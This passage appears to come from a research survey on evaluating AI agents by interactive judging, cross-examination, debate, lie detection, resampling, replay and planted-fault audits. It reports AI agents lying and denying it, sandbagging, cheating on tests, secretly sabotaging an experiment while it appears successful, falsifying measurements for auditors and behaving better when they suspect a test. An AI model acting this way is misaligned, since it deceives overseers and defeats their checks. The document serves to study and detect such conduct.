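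The judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* plays one of the family members. Before the run, it picks a role that can naturally create the situation, such as a child who might make an unsafe request. It then repeats the following steps for the criterion:

1. Inspect the scene, recent conversations and evidence so far, using tools that can read the game's state but not change it.
2. Plan a probe, meaning a situation to create, and decide what would count as a pass, a fail or too little evidence.
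3. Carry out the probe by talking and acting like any other character, and watch what the other character says and does afterwards.
4. Add the episode to the evidence and give a provisional verdict. Stop if there is direct evidence from the other character and another probe is unlikely to change the verdict. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

If the session runs out of time, a separate scoring step decides from the available evidence. The judge reports how confident it is, but high confidence alone doesn't end the test.

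The researchers compared this judge with one that read the log of an ordinary session and one that could search the log. All three used GPT-5.4-mini and the same scoring rules.

| | Reads the log | Searches the log | Takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a pass or fail verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Same, on conflict criteria | 19% | 22% | 100% |
| Matched the human label | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Human-labelled failures identified | 12 of 144 | 46 of 144 | 87 of 144 |

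The third row counts "too little evidence" as a wrong answer, which makes the passive judges look worse at judging than they are. Dividing the third row by the first gives a rough accuracy of about 59%, 74% and 76% for the verdicts each judge gave. The judge that took part was therefore hardly better at interpreting evidence than the one that searched the log. Its advantage was mostly that it had evidence to interpret more often, which is also how the researchers explain the result.

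Creating situations helped much less with criteria about memory, where the judge matched the human label only 33% of the time. To decide whether a character has remembered something correctly, the judge must find the original event in a long history, and one well-chosen conversation may not help it do so.

### The effect of the judge's presence

A judge that takes part can give away the answer. One criterion concerns how a parent responds when a child does something dangerous. If the judge says "Minjun, that is dangerous, do not touch it", it has already given the response the parent was supposed to give. The judge's instructions suggest telling the parent that Minjun is reaching for the big kitchen knife, and then waiting. A second model checks each probe before the judge uses it and can send it back up to six times if it is leading or sounds like a quiz. The judge's words never count as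 evidence, and a character can't pass simply by agreeing to a request such as fetching coffee.

The researchers did not compare results with and without this check, so its effect is unknown. They also did not compare how characters respond to a provoked insult and to one that arises naturally. Even a natural probe would show only how a character responds to an insult, not how often the family would argue unprompted. The judge also takes the place of a family member, who might have behaved differently.

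Being present also let the judge find a fault that none of the 32 criteria covered. While testing other things, it noticed a character that asked the same question again after every action.

These game characters had no obvious reason to look out for a judge. A more capable agent might notice that one relative keeps creating awkward situations and behave better around that relative, much as some models change their behaviour depending on what they believe a grader rewards. The read-only tools wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be reacting to the conversation.

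Tests of software can also interfere with each other. If the judge adds a fake duplicate to the customer list and merges it, its next test may fail because the list has changed. *GUITestScape* runs its tests in scenarios that can be reset, but a robot can't undo spilling the water.

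## Experiments on questioning the evaluated agent

Questioning an agent takes fewer resources than operating what it built, and it can't damage the database as long as the agent has no tools while it answers. But the judge gets only the agent's answers, and their value depends mostly on what the judge can compare them with.

### Explanations, copies and confrontations

The judge can ask the agent that deleted 412 customers how it decided that two records were duplicates. If the agent replies that it matched on email address, the judge has a new claim to check, but the answer proves nothing by itself. The agent may be covering something up, or it may be describing the method it would normally use instead of the one it did use.

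The judge can also ask several copies of the agent the same question. It saves the agent as it was at the end of the run, starts ten copies from that point, and asks each what it did with customers who share a name but have different email addresses. The copies can't see each other's answers. If seven say they kept both customers and three say they merged them, some of the answers must be false. If all ten agree, they may still be wrong, because every copy has the same "412 rows deleted" in its history. If the database discarded the change, all ten would report that the deletion worked.

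Finally, the judge can confront the agent with evidence, such as the 37 email addresses that still appear twice. If the judge first asks whether any address still appears twice, the agent has to answer before it knows what the judge has found. An agent that sees the count first can come up with an explanation to fit it, for example that married couples share these addresses.

A contradiction doesn't always show that the agent lied, because the agent may not have known the truth. *AgentDecept* (2026), which checks agents' reports against the record of what their code did, therefore treats output from code that ran at turn t as something the agent could know only from turn t + 1. Suppose the agent had counted the addresses, seen the 37 duplicates, and then written its report. The three labels would apply as follows.

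| What the agent reports | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No duplicates remain" | Falsification | The record contradicts an explicit claim |
| "Some records may benefit from a later review" | Equivocation | The wording plays down a problem the agent had seen |
| "I removed 412 duplicates, and the job is complete" | Concealment | The report implies completeness but omits a known problem |

If the agent had never run the count, equivocation and concealment wouldn't apply, because both require that it already knew about the problem.

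### Cross-examination in debate

The theory behind questioning separate copies comes from research on debate. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Researchers hope the two systems will narrow their dispute to one small claim that the judge can check. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people playing the AI systems and found that dishonest debaters often escaped by being vague.

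In one of the physics problems, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The argument works only because it uses "the iceberg" in two senses. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The debater switched to whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged.

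The researchers' remedy was to save a copy of each debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can later ask that copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the opponent can attack the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Under the rules, the opponent can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show. An answer that the copy gives more than half the time will appear at least once in ten independent tries with a probability above 99.9%.

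Like "the iceberg", "duplicate" can change meaning from one answer to the next. Asked why it deleted the record of one of two women named Maria Lopez, the agent could define a duplicate as a record with the same name. Asked why it left two records for John Smith, it could define a duplicate as a record with the same email address. A copy of the agent that is asked only for the definition, without seeing either case, can't tailor its answer to them.

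Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. In the formal version, the debaters have unlimited computing power, but the judge has only polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such debates can settle problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

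The difference arises because the computer's memory at each step may be too large for the judge to read. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask about one bit at a time, such as bit 5 of the memory at step 1,000. If the copies have a settled answer to every such question, their answers together describe a complete computation. Since its result is false, it must contain a wrong step. The honest debater can find that step by repeatedly picking the half that contains it, which takes n halvings for a computation of 2ⁿ steps.

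### Flaws that neither side can find

That method only works if the honest debater can tell which half contains the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters could often build *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Cross-examination doesn't help against these arguments, because the dishonest debater can commit to every step and answer every question consistently without knowing where the flaw is.

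Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that simple tests show is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. To argue that it is prime, a debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could tell which one for any X could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The obfuscated arguments in their physics debates were much harder to tell from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step being right.

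Checking steps at random helps little when flaws are rare. If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 of them at random, the judge finds the flaw 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the same amount.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the opponent's job. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator only assigns each one a probability. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw in the prover's argument. If neither side knows where the flaw is, the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably identify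 a probability that is wrong. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

A prover with a correct argument can also lose under these rules. Suppose the prover defends the database clean-up by claiming, separately for each of the 412 deleted rows, that a matching record remains. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99.9% and the errors are independent, the chance that all 412 are true is 66%. At 99% each, it is below 2%. The prover would need to justify very precise probabilities for hundreds of rows, so it could lose even if every row was a real duplicate.

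An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't swing with small changes in the probabilities. In this case it could compare the list of distinct email addresses before and after the run. If the lists are the same, every deleted row's address still appears in some remaining record. (A version of the paper from July 2026 corrects the definition of stability, because a mistake in it had caused an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem.)

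Two debaters who have read only the transcript can't settle whether the deletion lasted, however well they argue, because debate adds no evidence about the database.

### Early experiments with contradictions and odd questions

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one language model cross-examine another about factual claims, such as the claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks questions, reads the answers, and can ask follow-ups for up to five rounds before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. It has no search engine, so it mostly has to look for contradictions. When asked directly about the god of marriage, the other model answered "Hymenaeus", and the examiner rejected the claim about Hera.

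The table shows F1 scores when GPT-3 played both parts, with wrong claims as the positive class.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Are you sure?" | 31.8 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Examination without follow-up questions | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One full examination | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Majority vote of three full examinations | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

Cross-examination did far better than asking the model whether it was sure, which caught only about a fifth of the wrong claims. The benefit of follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues say that removing them lowered the score on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3, but the 78.0 came from a majority vote of three examinations. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5. If the version without them was also a single examination, almost all of the difference came from taking a majority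 vote over three examinations.

The method fails when the questioned model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. In one case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and repeated the number when asked how many it has. An octahedron has six vertices and eight faces. The researchers read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the questioned model had given at least one false answer.

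*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's answers to 100 trivia questions with three further answers from the same model. All three repeated the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Asking for a confidence score along with the answer identified errors better than counting agreement, with an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790. Direct questions about confidence may have become more useful since GPT-3, although there were too few errors to show by how much. These were also honest mistakes, and a model trying to deceive could report high confidence.

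Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied lies in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counting an answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer under ordinary conditions. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", and it reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases in response to various follow-up questions.

They therefore asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying in general, some were about simple facts and others were nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. They reset the conversation after each question so one answer couldn't influence the next. A simple statistical classifier then used the pattern of answers to estimate whether the model had lied.

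The researchers trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on new topics and 0.76 in role-plays where the model had a reason to lie but was not told to, such as selling dogs from an unhealthy breed. When the model had adopted a user's wrong answer, the classifier scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the exact probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised that score to 0.74.

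The classifier's score also closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, so the classifier seems to detect a model's current tendency to lie more than a particular false statement. It could miss a model that had lied once but would answer truthfully from then on. It might likewise miss an agent that misreported one deletion in an otherwise honest run.

### Models trained to lie

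The odd questions did not work well in a later test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and deny it when asked. For example, one type deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, since a model trained to repeat a falsehood might believe it.

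They compared several ways of detecting lies. One used unrelated questions. Two others used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The first probe was applied while the model made the suspect statement. The second was applied as the model answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?", so this method didn't rely on the answer being honest. The figures are median balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50.

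| Method | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe during the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favours this judge because the researchers had already discarded cases where the reasoning didn't reveal the belief.

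To separate the effect of training from the effect of the type of lie, Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to hide what they believed about a user's gender. Asking unrelated questions did little better than guessing on these models too, so the method seems to work poorly on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or instructions. The probe that used "did you lie?" scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop on the trained models. None of the models had learned to evade the detectors, and a model that had might be even harder to catch.

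### Asking about misconduct

Researchers have also questioned models about cheating that nobody trained them to hide. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found models searching the internet for solutions to test tasks and attacking systems that were not part of the test. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had tried to do, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute concludes that asking models about cheating is not a reliable way to detect it.

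Asking an agent whether it cheated can be useful even when the answers are unreliable, because an admission can be stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose that 10% of agents cheat, half of those that cheat admit it when asked, and 1% of honest agents wrongly confess. An admission then raises the chance that an agent cheated from 10% to about 85%, while a denial lowers it only to about 5%.

Specific questions can bring out facts that an agent's report omits. Anthropic describes transcripts from 2026 in which models objected to an AI experiment they were supposed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly zeroed out vectors that the experiment needed and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked direct questions that required it to attest to its work. A judge that had asked only for a summary would probably have missed the change. Several other models also interfered without permission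 but reported it.

Other models have kept up a deception. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a summary of the company's tests of new models, reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or denied its previous actions. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than the earlier model o3, but would still submit falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. An auditor who checked the agent's answers only against the measurements the agent had submitted could find no inconsistency.

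The wording of a question affects what counts as an honest answer. An agent asked only whether it had said anything false could truthfully answer "no" after omitting the 37 remaining duplicates. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their last answer contained inaccurate statements or left out key facts. The paper counts a model as not confessing if it stands by its answer because it followed its own policies.

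Pressure makes an agent's answers harder to interpret, because an agent with no hidden goal might invent one in reply. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), scripted interrogators beg a model to reveal its hidden goal, cite a transparency law, or claim to see part of its secret instructions and ask it to fill in the blanks. When Cooney and colleagues built training data for their probe, they removed cases where an honest model falsely confessed.

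### Training models to admit failure

Developers can try to make a model's answers more reliable by training it to admit factual mistakes when asked, which can also make it more likely to confess a hidden objective in a later interrogation. Training can also make confessions less frequent, as *AuditBench* (2026) showed with models trained to conceal hidden behaviours.

Honest reporting may also be a fragile by-product of training for something else. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report failures, but the reward depended only on whether it solved the puzzle. Across 20 repeats of the same training, the finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

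Tiny differences were enough to greatly change how often models admitted their failures. When the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding errors, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. They also saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random choices. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

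The reward can also discourage a model from admitting failure. A model admits failure only in an answer that failed, and training penalizes the whole answer, including the admission. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from the penalty raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-up tests did not show that the exemption reliably made the runs more alike.

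Joglekar and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, explicitly rewarded reporting. One of Feng and colleagues' other experiments suggests why a clear rule might help. They taught models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to use it, and after further training its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, the models in 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Admissions are harder to train this way, though, because the model must first recognise its failure.

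Recognising the failure may not be enough to make a model admit it, either. Feng and colleagues inserted a paragraph break at the point where the model had learned to begin its reports, which made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a verifier had rejected the answer did not make them more consistent. A judge that shows an agent proof of a failure therefore may not get an admission.

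Most of these models were much smaller than current agents, and the study measured whether they volunteered an admission, not how they answered questions. Admissions also varied widely across eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model that had instructions to report failures. Evaluators should therefore retest an agent's honesty after a developer retrains it, even if its success rate hasn't changed.

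### When the agent doesn't know why it acted

An honest agent can also give a false explanation. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine a coding agent that has put a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may have been scheming or confused, and the two need very different remedies. Asking the agent may not settle which it was, because it may not have reliable knowledge of its own motives.

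*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives some evidence of this problem. The researchers used examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the test. They inserted each example into a conversation as if the model had just written it, then asked the model about its motives. They also presented the same examples to it as another AI system's work. In both cases, a model with extra training on artificial documents was more positive about the behaviour than ordinary Llama. Its answers about its own motives may therefore have expressed a general attitude to reward hacking rather than a memory of why it acted.

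The question may also influence the answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context easily changes a language model's beliefs and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. Asking "Why did you hide the 37 duplicates?" might therefore produce a guilty-sounding explanation from an agent that never knew about them.

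These problems matter less when the judge can look up the answer. If the agent says it matched on email address and its script matched on name, the explanation is false whether the agent lied or was mistaken. One of Cooney and colleagues' models denied knowing the user's gender, but used feminine forms such as "je suis allée" when it translated the user's diary-like sentences into French. The researchers could compare this definite denial with the translation, but a judge can't check an agent's stated motive in the same way.

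In many cases, the judge could have found the fault without asking, for example by reading the matching script and seeing that it used names. The agent's answer then helps mainly by suggesting where to look. An honest agent might point to the deletions it was least sure about, which would save the judge from checking all 412, but a dishonest one could point to rows it knew were real duplicates. To guard against this, the judge can also check a random sample of the deleted rows against the backup. If 25 of the 412 deletions were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 72% of the time, whatever the agent said.

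## Experiments on resampling and replaying the agent's actions

A judge that doubts the agent's explanation can restore the database and the conversation to the moment before the delete command and have the agent act again. This resampling shows what else the agent might have done. The judge can also change one thing before the replay, such as replacing the name-matching script with one that matches on email address, to test whether the script caused the failure. AJ-Bench's replays only rebuilt the final state and did not have the agent act again.

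### How many samples a judge needs

Let p be the chance that the agent misbehaves in any one sample. The chance that k independent samples are all clean is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one shows the misconduct is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent misbehaves in 5% of samples, a judge that draws 20 samples will see the misconduct about 64% of the time, and it needs 59 samples to raise that to 95%. Twenty clean samples are therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent behaves well, since one that misbehaved 14% of the time would still produce 20 clean samples about once in 20 tries.

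The formula assumes that the judge detects every case of misconduct. If it detects only two thirds of cases, the 64% drops to 49%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean samples will also raise at least one false alarm in a third of clean batches of 20, so a single flag doesn't prove misconduct.

More samples don't help with an agent that misbehaves every time, because the first sample already contains the misconduct and a judge that looks for differences between samples won't find any. They also don't help if the agent misbehaves only under a rare trigger. Suppose it deletes genuine customers only while another program is importing records. No import is running on the judge's test copy, so p is zero there, and P is therefore zero however large k is.

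The judge's choice of starting points also matters. Suppose 5% of customer tables always lead the agent to misbehave and the rest never do. The judge will catch the problem 5% of the time if it draws 20 samples from one randomly chosen table, but 64% of the time if it draws one sample from each of 20 randomly chosen tables.

### Agreement among samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used disagreement among samples as a sign of error in written answers. The idea is that a model tends to repeat facts it knows but invents something different each time it guesses. *SAC3* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The model answers once at a low temperature, which limits randomness in its word choice, and then several more times at a higher one. The score is near 0 if the later answers agree with the first and near 1 if they don't.

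Semantic entropy (2024) first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If a share p_c of the answers falls into group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

This entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and about 1.03 when they split into groups of five, three and two (using natural logarithms). *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still includes SelfCheckGPT among the methods it tests.

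*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement can be misleading with agents. The researchers ran three multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up the work, on 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They then repeated runs from the beginning, three times each. Of 54 successful runs, 39 failed at least once when repeated, while only 37 of the 536 failed runs succeeded at least once.

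In this collection, mixed results were much more common after a success than after a failure. A judge that treated instability as a sign of error would have doubted most of the successes and trusted most of the failures. This pattern probably reflects how hard the tasks were. On tasks an agent usually gets right, an unusual result is more likely to be a mistake.

These numbers measure whether each run succeeded, not whether different runs gave the same answer. On one task, three replays that began identically produced three different unsupported answers, which semantic entropy might have detected. The temperature was 0 throughout, so that setting doesn't guarantee identical runs.

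### Resampling a line of reasoning

A judge can also resample the agent's written reasoning, which is simpler because there is no environment to restore. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling to study which steps in a model's reasoning matter.

Suppose the agent wrote "People with the same name are probably the same person" before writing a name-matching script. The judge cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and has the model continue from there 100 times. If 90% of the continuations that make the same assumption lead to a name-matching script, compared with 30% of the others, the assumption probably had a large influence. If the two rates are equal, it probably had little, even though it sounds like a reason.

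Removing a sentence can also appear to have no effect because the model writes the same thought again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a thought is to removal. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses resampling to correct errors. Its method keeps the reasoning up to the last validated step and has the model try a different path from there.

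Experimenters can also change who appears to have said something. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues moved a wrong claim, word for word, between the model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared outside their own thoughts. An agent may therefore leave a mistake alone partly because the mistake is its own, and a judge reading a single transcript could easily miss this.

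### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, developers want to know which step to fix. The usual test for this is Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs in which experts marked the decisive step, the earliest one that would have made the run succeed if corrected. Judges that only read the log do badly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method in the original study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

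Some of the experts' labels may be wrong, because the experts also worked from logs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they trusted but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

Ma and colleagues therefore tested each diagnosis by acting on it. Their system, DoVer, divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, and a language model names a suspected mistake in each. DoVer then edits the plan or an instruction at that point, keeps everything before it, and reruns the agents from there three times.

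Of 234 such tests on web and research tasks, 49 confirmed the diagnosis, 16 partly supported it and 46 refuted it. Confirmation required at least two of the three runs to succeed. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the agent had failed to find a file, but the agent had already opened it. When DoVer told the agent to open the file, it did so and still failed.

The other 123 tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive. An altered replay can therefore fail even when the diagnosis is right.

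*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label training data for a judge that reads only the log. A model that knew the correct answer went through each failed run from the start, correcting one step at a time and replaying the rest, until a correction made the run succeed. The researchers labelled that step as decisive. They also created failures by inserting errors into successful runs. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify the decisive step.

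The table shows how often each model named the right step on Who&When without seeing the correct answer to the task.

| Model reading the log | Hand-built systems | Automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 20.7% | 37.3% |

The training clearly helped the small model, but on hand-built systems it only roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4, leading by about one case. Its lead was larger on mathematics runs from the researchers' own collection, where it scored 57.6% and Claude scored 46.0%. That lead partly reflects familiarity with the labelling method, because the same procedure produced both the training and test labels.

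### Repairs that work by luck

A replay can succeed even if the changed step had nothing to do with the failure, because the agent may do better on its second try. This is a problem for AgenTracer's labels, since the search that produces them tries each step once and stops at the first success. If each replay has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, a search through ten harmless steps will stop at one of them 65% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) attributes the failure to a step if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success, so it could make the same mistake.

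Luan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing their 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Change a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Start again from the beginning | up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Change a suspicious step, with advice about the problem | 1 | 20.1% |

The targeted change did much better than the others, so luck can't explain most of its success. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step and how much came from the advice.

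A rerun can produce an accepted answer without fixing the original failure. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. It never obtained the weather data in either the original run or the rerun. In the rerun, it gave the accepted answer of 30% but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured luck directly. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The system restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does this five times with the agent's original action, as a control. The score is

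repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of 13 models proposed a new email at that step. In each case, four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one of the five controls. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of the five controls did, so its score was −60 points. Without the control, the correction would have looked useless rather than harmful.

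The control also makes a large difference overall. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had chosen failures that tended to recur. The 13 models scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points on 62 failures, with Grok 4.7 highest. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These scores look much better than those on Who&When, but the tasks differ. If an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a model can succeed by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. A test based on a single label would accept only one of these fixes. A judge can also match labels by relying on a step's position, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends measuring how far a judge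 improves on a rule that uses only position. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

The models in ReplayRCA couldn't run replays before answering, so the study doesn't measure what replay would add to their diagnoses. If the most successful of the 13 models' corrections were used for each failure, 72.3% of continuations would succeed, compared with 55.8% for Grok 4.7 alone. A judge that could test several ideas might therefore do better. The 72.3% is probably too high, though, because picking the best of 13 results also favors lucky ones.

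Testing one change at a time can miss failures with two causes. If an agent makes two mistakes and either alone would ruin the run, correcting one changes nothing, so both steps look harmless. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles combinations with Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting a step over every possible order of corrections. If correcting both mistakes raises the success rate from 0 to 100%, each gets a value of 50 percentage points. The method's published tests used artificial models with known causes, so they don't show how well it works on real agents.

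### Whether the restored run matches the original

Altered replay depends on an accurate copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether they could make such copies in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. Every copy had the same digital fingerprint as the saved state.

The five copies also behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position, every copy matched the original run. The final grade was the same in all these runs, so a judge that compared only grades would have missed the problem.

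A judge can detect such errors by comparing an unaltered replay with the original run. Comparing the altered and unaltered replays with each other isn't enough, because both may start from the same faulty copy. The difference between them would then show the effect of the change in that copy, but it might not explain the run that failed.

The judge must also decide whether to change the environment along with the agent's history. If it removes the mistaken deletion from the conversation but leaves the customers missing from the database, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence about the original failure.

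### Irreversible actions, cost and signs of repetition

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone for a second run. A simulated mail server avoids this problem, as long as it behaves like the real one. Outside services can also change between runs. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request because there had been too many, although it had accepted the same request in the original run.

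People's behavior is even harder to replay. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then repeats the user's later messages. This keeps the comparison controlled, but the user might have responded differently to the new reply.

A judge deciding before an irreversible action doesn't know how the run will end. Canale and Soulis also had models watch the same runs as they unfolded and let them replace one irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on failing runs was 30.6 points in this test, compared with 45.2 when it read the whole log afterwards. Three other models showed no clear difference. Developers can also use resampling as a live safeguard by having the agent choose again before it takes a risky action.

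Replays also require preparation. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for their tests, because messages alone don't contain enough information to restore a run. They had to collect new runs and save a checkpoint at every step, and adding checkpoints to existing agent software took considerable work.

Replaying a run can take much more compute than reading its log. If a run has 50 steps and the judge tests a change at each one, with five altered and five unaltered continuations, it needs 500 partial runs. These average about half the original length, so they take about as much compute as 250 full runs. Choosing one suspicious step from the log first would reduce this to ten partial runs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which adjusts how agents manage the information they are given, uses replays only when the existing evidence doesn't establish the cause.

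Five continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 50% with or without the change, the measured difference in success rate between two sets of five will typically be off by about 32 percentage points. Averaging over many failures reduces this error, but a developer investigating one failed run would need more continuations.

Altered replay may take more work with better agents, because their failures are rarer and harder to reproduce. Canale and Soulis had a stronger agent attempt 70 tasks three times each and found only three failures that recurred when it tried again. On replay, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in those three cases, so none of the failures was consistent enough to use.

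Finally, a restored copy of the agent doesn't remember the earlier samples, but it may notice traces of them in its surroundings, such as files dated later than the current run or 15 identical messages on a mail server. It could then conclude that it is in a test and behave better than usual. In that case, p in the formula would be lower in testing than in real use, and extra samples would only make the judge more confident in the wrong estimate.

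## Audits with a planted fault

Researchers can also plant a fault to test a whole investigation rather than a single judge's verdict. One group builds a flaw into a model or a piece of work, hides it from the investigators, and counts how often they find it. The investigators can combine methods such as questioning a model, sampling its answers and reading its files, so the test is closer to a real audit than a trial of one tool would be.

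Researchers call this an auditing game. A red team plants faults and a blue team looks for them. With the customer database, a red team could prepare five cleaned-up tables, delete 25 genuine customers from two of them, and give the other three a harmless oddity, such as surnames in capitals. Those three tables show whether the blue team raises false alarms.

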